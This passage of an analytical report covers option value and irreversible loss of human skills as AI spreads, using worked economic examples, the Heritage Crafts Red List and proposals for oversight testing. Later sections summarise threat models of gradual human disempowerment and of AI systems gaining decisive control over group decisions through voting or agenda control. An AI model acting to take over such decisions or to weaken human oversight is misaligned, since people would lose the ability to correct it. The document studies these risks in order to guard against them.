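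Now suppose that D is 30. The scheme has a 0.2 probability of being worth 100, perhaps because AI tools turn out to make mistakes that only people trained without them can catch, and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average it is worth 20, so a company that learned nothing more would close it in the second period and get 30. A company that learned the scheme's value first would keep it if it was worth 100 and close it if not. That company would get 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44 on average, so the option value is 44 − 30 = 14.

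The company should therefore close the scheme now only if the immediate gain exceeds 14. If the gain is 10, keeping the scheme is better by 4. If the gain is 20, the company should close it, even though it can never reopen it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the 14, which is the value of learning if the scheme survives, from the 4, which is the net advantage of keeping it and is closer to what investors mean by the value of an option.

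This calculation assumes that closure is permanent. If the company could restart the scheme later at a cost of 40, it would do so if the scheme turned out to be worth 100, and would net 60. Closing now would then be worth 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36, and the advantage of keeping the scheme open would fall from 14 to 8. The Finnish accountants regained much of their skill within two years, so a loss like theirs justifies less caution than the loss of everyone who could teach the skill.

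Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, which continues while governments wait for better science. A hospital that delays using AI until it knows whether doctors will lose skill misses whatever the AI would have found in the meantime. These losses count against waiting in the first period.

### An option that nobody recognizes

The company in the example learns what its scheme is worth by waiting. But when a loss is hard to notice, people may keep something valuable for years and still not see its value. The economists' model does not cover this problem, so the following extension is original to this report.

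Suppose that if the scheme is worth 100, the company recognizes this only with probability q. Otherwise it closes the scheme and gets 30. Keeping the scheme is then worth:

0.2q × 100 + (1 − 0.2q) × 30 = 30 + 14q

The option value is therefore 14q. If q is 0, the option is worth nothing, because the company pays to keep the scheme open and then closes it anyway. Regular tests of what staff can do without AI would be worth 7 if they raised q from 0.25 to 0.75, but they would be worth nothing for this decision if the company had already closed the scheme for good.

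The company may also make the opposite mistake and keep a worthless scheme, which loses it 30. If it keeps a worthless scheme with probability f, the option value falls to 14q − 24f, which is 8.1 when q is 0.75 and f is 0.1. If older staff praise the scheme equally often whether or not it is valuable, q and f are equal and the option value is negative. The company should then ignore their praise, just as people should give little weight to complaints of moral decline if others would make them whether or not morals had declined.

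### Wild corn in Mexico

In 1977 a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, turned up a wild relative of corn in an area with plans for development. The plant grows back every year without replanting and is immune to several major corn viruses. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, calculated that American farmers spent about $150 per hectare on seed and preparing the ground, across some 28 million hectares of corn. A perennial crop bred from the wild plant might save them about $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla called this figure highly conjectural.

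Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used the plant to show how to calculate an option value. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the land would bring a benefit from a new corn, worth up to $6.82 billion, and a 90% chance that developing it would bring a benefit, worth up to $7 billion. The expected later benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, so a planner who expected to learn nothing more would choose development.

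The option value was $328 million, so a planner should develop the land at once only if this brings at least that much more in the first period than preserving it. A planner who overlooked the chance of learning more would develop the land for any gain over preserving it.

The figures illustrate a method and do not measure the land's actual worth. Fisher and Hanemann chose many of them, including the maximum benefit of development. They also admitted to "cheating", because researchers had already found the plant by the time they wrote. They suggested treating the option value as the value in 1976, the year before the discovery. If someone had cleared the land that year, no harvest statistic would have shown the loss.

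Few economists have estimated option values from real data. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica. But uncertainty mattered less than getting more ordinary values right, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. The effect was much larger in a survey of 158 people about improving a lake in Iowa. They valued the chance to wait a year and learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These results suggest that institutions should look for obvious costs and benefits they have left out before calculating an option value.

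### When only the change brings information

Waiting is useful only if people can learn while they wait. Botanists can study a wild plant without clearing its habitat, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a rock formation off California contains enough oil. The economist Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that if people can learn only by developing, the case for waiting weakens. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. But they thought such situations were uncommon in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is usually about the value of what development would destroy.

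AI is partly like the oil, since nobody could have measured how detection programs affect endoscopists until some endoscopists used them. But if every endoscopist used them, researchers would have no comparison group. Fisher and Hanemann stressed that the right decision depends on how much development it takes to get the information.

Suppose the company runs its training scheme in ten equal offices, and closing it in one would show whether the other nine should keep it. The office that closed the scheme would yield 3 in the second period, and the other nine would yield 0.9 × 44 = 39.6, for a total of 42.6. Closing the scheme everywhere would yield 30, and so would keeping it everywhere without learning anything. But if the company had to close the scheme in nine offices to learn this, the total would be 31.4.

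A trial in one office can also understate the loss, because its managers could still hire people who had trained elsewhere without AI. Its staff could also get help from colleagues in the other offices, much as the Finnish accountants got help from their colleagues.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when people can choose any level of development between none and all.

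### Preferences that have not formed yet

The future value of a preserved canyon or training scheme depends partly on what people will want later. In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) asked how quickly people should use up a resource when their successors may care about it more or less than they do. They did not assume that later generations will love nature more; those generations may live in a more synthetic world and be pleased with it.

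In the simplest version of their model, people benefit from the resource only by consuming it, and at some unknown date the value of consuming it rises or falls by a certain proportion. If the possible rises and falls balance out on average, the best rate of use is the same as if preferences were certain never to change. People today have a reason to conserve more of the resource only if they expect their successors to value it more on average.

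This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which uncertainty gave the company a reason to wait even though its scheme was probably worthless. The two cases differ in whether learning changes what anyone does. In the simplest model, later people use up what remains at the same pace however much they value it, so knowing their preferences in advance would not help.

The same can happen to the company. Suppose its scheme will be worth either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and closing it still yields 30. The option value is zero because the scheme will never be worth more than the alternative. If the scheme will instead be worth either 0 or 40, the average is still 20, but half the time it will be worth more than closing it, so the option value is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 − 30 = 5.

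Beltratti and colleagues assume that preferences change independently of what people decide about the resource. But the decision can also shape later preferences. If the utilities had flooded Hells Canyon, people who grew up beside the reservoir might have enjoyed boating on it and never wished for a canyon. Elster called preferences like these adaptive. A planner who consulted only those people would conclude that the dam had been a good idea.

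It seems better to count everyone's enjoyment of what they have than to ignore preferences that a loss has shaped, because preservation shapes preferences too. A woman who grew up rafting through the canyon may love it for much the same reason that others love the reservoir, so excluding only the reservoir's admirers would decide the question in advance. Boaters' enjoyment of the reservoir is a real benefit of the dam, but it is not evidence that the canyon was worth little, because they never knew the canyon. Similarly, the rafter may know little about life beside a reservoir.

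People who grew up with the canyon could still persuade Congress to allow a dam if they came to prefer a lake, but people who grew up with the lake could not get the canyon back. A planner who does not know which preference people will form therefore has some reason to preserve the canyon, even without deciding which preference is better. That reason is stronger the more likely later people are to want the canyon, and the more they would want it.

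MacIntyre held that people can recognize what a practice such as chess offers only by taking part in it. If the same is true of the training scheme, and the company keeps the manuals but trains nobody that way, no new employee will know enough to want it. To keep the choice open, the company would have to keep training some people without AI, then let them try the AI tools and ask which way they would rather have learned.

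## Proposals for monitoring losses and keeping human options open

An employer who wants to keep some people trained to work without AI has to know which skills are running out of practitioners. In the UK, the charity Heritage Crafts has published this kind of information about traditional crafts since 2017.

### A red list for crafts

The charity Heritage Crafts bases its Red List of Endangered Crafts on the method conservationists use for threatened species. Its *Categories of risk* classes a craft as viable if there are enough craftspeople to pass its skills on to the next generation. An endangered craft still has enough, but its future is in serious doubt. A critically endangered craft could soon have no practitioners in the UK, perhaps because it has few trainees or earns too little.

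For the 2025 edition, the charity contacted more than 900 organisations and people, according to IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published*. It asked how many skilled craftspeople and trainees each craft had and what threatened its future. Of the 285 crafts in that edition, 115 were viable and 93, including organ building, were endangered. Another 72, including glove making, were critically endangered, and five, including gold beating, had died out in the UK. Shops still sell plenty of gloves, so sales figures would not show that British glove making is in trouble. The list gives an earlier warning because it counts skilled glove makers and trainees.

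Heritage Crafts had funded 79 projects to support listed crafts by May 2025 (*Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions*). The grants are small, at up to £2,500 per project, and the money all comes from donations and charitable trusts (Heritage Crafts' *Endangered Crafts Fund*). At that maximum, 79 grants would total less than £200,000. The charity also gives trainees bursaries of up to £4,000 (IHBC's *Heritage Crafts awards 20 new training bursaries*). One grant went to Elliot Walker, a glassblower who is trying to revive mouth-blown flat glass, which was listed as extinct in 2023. A few crafts, such as side saddle making, have recovered enough to be given a new label, "resurgent".

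It is unclear how much of this recovery the list and the grants caused. Heritage Crafts partly credits the pandemic, when more people wanted handmade goods and tried to support small businesses. It also has no comparison group of similar crafts that got no help.

The counts are also a poor guide to how fast crafts are declining. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of endangered and critically endangered crafts rose from 146 to 165, but 17 crafts in those categories were new entries, so most of the increase may come from assessing more crafts. The list also has a moving baseline of its own. Its "extinct" category includes only crafts that died out within the past generation, which excludes a craft that disappeared in 1950.

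### What a list for AI would record

A similar list for skills that AI displaces would face a further difficulty, because a headcount can include people who may have lost the skill. Someone who stops making gloves is no longer counted as a glove maker, but a radiologist who has not read a scan unaided for five years is still counted as a radiologist. Gan and Gan (2026) similarly point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that counting the people who check automated work does not establish that they can find the errors.

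The list would therefore need test results. Radiotherapy planning, working out where to aim radiation and how much to give, is a plausible first entry. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes cancer clinicians who used an AI planning tool and reported that their skill at planning and checking by hand had declined. The entry would record how many staff had made a plan from scratch in the past year and how independent examiners rated those plans. It would also record how many trainees were learning the skill, how many people could teach it, and how long a hospital would need to rebuild it after losing it.

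For a contested practice such as the student essay, the entry would also have to state what different people think the practice is for, since a replacement can serve one purpose and not the others. The list would need a category that the Red List lacks, for skills that people have examined and chosen to give up. Without it, the list would keep growing, with cursive handwriting alongside the ability to notice a dangerous radiotherapy plan, and it would become hard to tell which losses were serious.

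### Gradual disempowerment

Even a complete list of skills might not reveal a loss of influence over society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power, and might never get it back.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can influence both deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but this dependence may matter more. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, whoever they vote for. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely mainly on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

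People can lose influence without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so its managers hand over more decisions to AI too. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. Suppose AI companies earn most of a country's income, and the state taxes them to pay everyone an allowance. People then have money again, but they rely on the state for it, and the state no longer depends on their taxes.

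Familiar indicators could look excellent even as people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future with rapid growth, less crime and more efficient public services in which people can no longer direct any of it. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal in the states around them.

The argument is a forecast that depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Norway is also a partial counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build in time may survive when a state no longer depends on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer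 that oil never replaced Norway's police, judges and civil servants.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes indicators to show whether people are losing influence to AI. For the economy, it suggests measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. For culture, it suggests measuring the share of widely consumed content that people create, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. For politics, it suggests measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. The paper acknowledges that many of these social systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people now.

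*Memetic Capture* (2026) turns the cultural part into an index with four components: how much culture people produce, how much they select, how much of their social time they spend with one another, and how diverse AI-generated culture is. The last component reaches its maximum when AI output is at least as varied as a baseline of human work. If officials took that baseline from a year when most writers already used chatbots, the index could show full diversity after much of the variety had gone.

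### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, propose three measures that apply to any group decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a question if they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would take away that power. The measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

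Suppose five loan officers at a bank decide by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The bank then starts replacing officers with AI systems that vote.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

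Replacing the third officer lets the AI systems approve a loan by themselves and leaves the people unable to do so, though it may look like another small step.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. A second route is to remove people from the decision without giving their votes to anyone. The third, agenda control, is harder to see. The bank could keep all five officers but let an AI system choose which applications they read. Anyone who looked only at the vote would see no change. But if they started from the full pile of applications, they would find that the AI system belonged to every coalition that could approve a loan, because the officers would read only the applications it chose.

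The model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition can settle every question. A human dictator would also fit this description, so the measure of who belongs to the coalition is essential.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave that state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. The report therefore recommends that organisations assess in advance whether they could restore human decision-making. The bank could do this by having its officers handle a random batch of applications from the full pile every quarter, with the AI switched off.

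A plan to retrain people when the need arises would fail such a test. In an example by Gan and Gan, new training takes four periods to have any effect, and an organisation loses 10% of its remaining skill each period. To have enough skill throughout, it must start with about 37% more than it needs.

### High use is not the same as lost control

Many of these indicators measure how much people use AI, but high use does not necessarily mean disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would consider that a good thing, and people would not necessarily have lost any important power. Similarly, in their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues do not count an individual user's deference to an AI as disempowering in itself.

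AI adoption figures do not measure how involved people remain in decisions. Two town councils might both have AI draft 80% of their planning decisions, but the councillors in one set the criteria, send drafts back and can explain each result to the neighbours, while those in the other sign whatever they receive.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. These figures are more informative than adoption rates, but a falling override rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped reading its recommendations. *Memetic Capture* would make a minimum override rate part of the definition of meaningful oversight, but such a minimum could do harm. If an AI system were right 99% of the time and officials had to override it at least 3% of the time, at least two-thirds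 of their overrides would be mistakes.

The forum post suggests a better approach, which is to send the overseers cases they should reject and see whether they do. If each council received 20 drafts with a serious planted error, and one caught 17 while the other caught four, the difference between them would be clear. A commenter on the post warns that such tests mostly catch the failures that testers expect. The tests also miss people who spot a problem but are afraid to act on it, or act too slowly.

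A bad score could mean that the second council's members cannot find the errors or that they trust the drafts too much, so they would also need an unaided test.

### Five ways to keep options open

Measuring a decline does not stop it. The main proposals for keeping human abilities available preserve different things, and different people bear the cost.

| Measure | What it preserves | Main cost | Who pays |
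|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | The skill of people who practise | Slower work, and perhaps more errors | Employers, and sometimes patients or clients |
| Regular unassisted tests | Knowledge of how much skill is left | Staff and examiners' time | Employers, schools and regulators |
| Groups that adopt late | A comparison group, and for a while people who can teach | Delayed benefits | The people those groups serve |
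| Archives of practice | Records, tools and examples | Recording and storage | Charities and public funders |
| Protected human roles | Authority, and experience of using it | Lost efficiency | Employers, customers and taxpayers |

One proposal is to schedule time for working without AI. Nuclear power has a strict rule of this kind. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and that one who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Medicine mostly has suggestions rather than rules. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that doctors set aside time for "AI-free" practice, and staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* wanted a plan that would require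 some unaided work.

Some clinicians already practise their skills without a rule requiring it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* describes a radiation oncologist who makes at least one treatment plan a week without AI and calls this "sharpening the blade". It also describes a physicist who runs a weekly bet in which colleagues predict the AI's plan before seeing it, and the closest guess wins a coffee. The bet costs almost nothing and makes people think through the case first, though predicting a plan is easier than making one. When clinicians do plan without AI, they can compare their plan with the AI's before treatment, so the patient need not be worse off and the hospital pays only for the clinician's time.

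Trainees may need more than one unaided plan a week, because they have no skill to maintain yet. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting their access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Hospitals would lose some of the trainees' output for years, and the evidence that the restriction is necessary varies by specialty. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for staff who perform ultrasound scans, supports keeping unaided scanning in the curriculum but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that profession.

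**Regular unassisted tests.** Testing people without AI help matters more as AI gets better, according to a numerical model by Gan and Gan. They compare organisations whose automated checkers differ in quality. People and software together detect 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But people add little to the best checker, so the organisation using it saves money by giving up routine practice. When the checker first fails, that organisation's staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the worst checker.

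These figures come from assumptions, but they show how a careful manager could still let a skill decline. Keeping enough skill to detect at least half of all errors during any failure would raise the first organisation's costs by about 15%. With the weaker checkers, it would not raise costs, because staff already practise enough.

In education, the main burden is teachers' time, as with Cornell's oral exams. Supervised tests may still be worth that time, because teachers can't tell from finished work whether a student practised. Yao makes the same point about programmers.

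In a stepped-wedge rollout, all sites eventually get a new tool, but in stages and usually in random order. If 12 hospitals started three at a time, six months apart, researchers could use those still waiting to see what was happening to doctors without the tool. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) lists this as one way to evaluate medical AI. It also proposes an earlier phase in which the AI runs silently, without affecting care, while the hospital records how often it disagrees with clinicians. That phase would provide a record of unassisted human decisions, the baseline that most studies of deskilling lack.

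The delay puts patients at the last hospitals at a disadvantage. If the pooled trials of colonoscopy programs are a good guide, doctors without one would find adenomas in about 80 fewer patients per 1,000. A rollout like this also lasts only 18 months from the first group to the last, so it could reveal a quick loss of skill but not the effects of training with AI for ten years. To study those effects, some medical schools would have to delay using AI for much longer, and their students might reasonably object.

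**Archives of practice.** The Endangered Material Knowledge Programme, based at the British Museum, pays researchers to document how people make and use things. *Announcing the 2026 Cohort of EMKP Grant Projects!* (Anthony, 2026) lists 27 new projects, bringing the total to 152. One is about the last potters of Vanuatu, and another will digitise twentieth-century records of the last traditional potters in the Western Balkans.

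Such records can save a great deal, but even watching every film of a potter does not teach someone to make the pot. A potter judges by touch whether the clay is too wet and often cannot put that judgement into words. A learner acquires it by making bad pots while someone more skilled corrects her, and a film cannot provide that correction. Films also include only what the person filming thought worth recording.

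People revive skills from records, usually with help from a related skill that people still practise. Elliot Walker was already a glassblower when he took up flat glass, and the Finnish accountants had old client files and colleagues who had learned the work before automation. Museums can do more than an archive by employing someone to practise a skill. According to White's *Radcliffe Red List of critically endangered crafts* (2019), linen damask weaving in Ireland stopped being a commercial craft at the end of the 1960s and has survived in museums since. It is still listed as critically endangered on the UK's Red List.

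A hospital or law firm could keep its juniors' drafts together with their supervisors' comments, and record some of the conversations about the drafts. Researchers could later use the drafts to compare work from different periods, and teachers could use the comments. But the hospital or firm would still need a few supervisors who had learned from comments on their own drafts.

**Protected human roles.** Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for matters such as military force and critical infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and taxes on AI revenue that would subsidise human participation elsewhere. They warn that companies gain more by evading a rule the more it costs them, and that countries that follow such rules may fall behind countries that don't. They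 expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

People in a protected role can also become unable to perform it properly. The EU's AI Act requires that people with the necessary competence oversee high-risk systems, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how they are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. The bladder cancer review points out that hospital clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day and cannot watch every AI output closely. A law protecting the role would therefore also have to protect the time and practice that the role requires.

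### The long reflection

Some philosophers want to keep options open on a much larger scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from catastrophes that could end its future, it should begin a "long reflection", a period of perhaps centuries in which people would work out what kind of future would be best and postpone irreversible choices until they had. Ordinary life, science and politics would continue. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), treats a full long reflection as an ideal and puts more weight on keeping many options open and letting societies try different ways of living.

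As in the case for sparing Hells Canyon, waiting has value if people can learn something that would change their decision. The argument is stronger for humanity as a whole, because no other society would have the lost thing for us to copy. If losses can take generations to notice, a few years of public debate would not be enough.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post that irreversible change mostly comes from many small choices that add up, like the decisions about single rivers that worried Krutilla, and rarely from one big choice that people could postpone. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. It would have to overrule people's decisions about their businesses and homes, and those people may not share the philosophers' interest in deliberating. Ord's proposal also begins only after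 humanity has become safe, so it offers little guidance on changes already under way.

Delay also has drawbacks. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that new technology might cure. Ord estimates that each year's delay would put only about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach, but people who are ill now could die waiting for a cure. Supporters can reply that medicine could continue during the reflection, because most treatments can be withdrawn. That is true of a new antibiotic but less clear for a treatment that stopped ageing, which would save many lives and might also permanently change families, careers and politics.

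People might also use their open options badly. After centuries of debate, they could make a worse choice than the one available at the start, or a dictator could take over while they were still deliberating. Some options are better closed, and countries that abolished slavery meant to rule it out permanently. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox": to keep most questions open, a society may first have to fix some rules permanently, such as protections for free debate. Whoever chose those rules would be making an irreversible choice before the debate had begun.

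Hanson also doubted that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a world of discussion without large changes might come to regard it as proper, and if ending it required broad agreement, a small group could block that indefinitely. The contentment of people raised this way would be an adaptive preference, and weak evidence about what they had missed. A fixed end date would reduce the risk of an endless reflection, but people would then have to decide by that date even if they had learned nothing.
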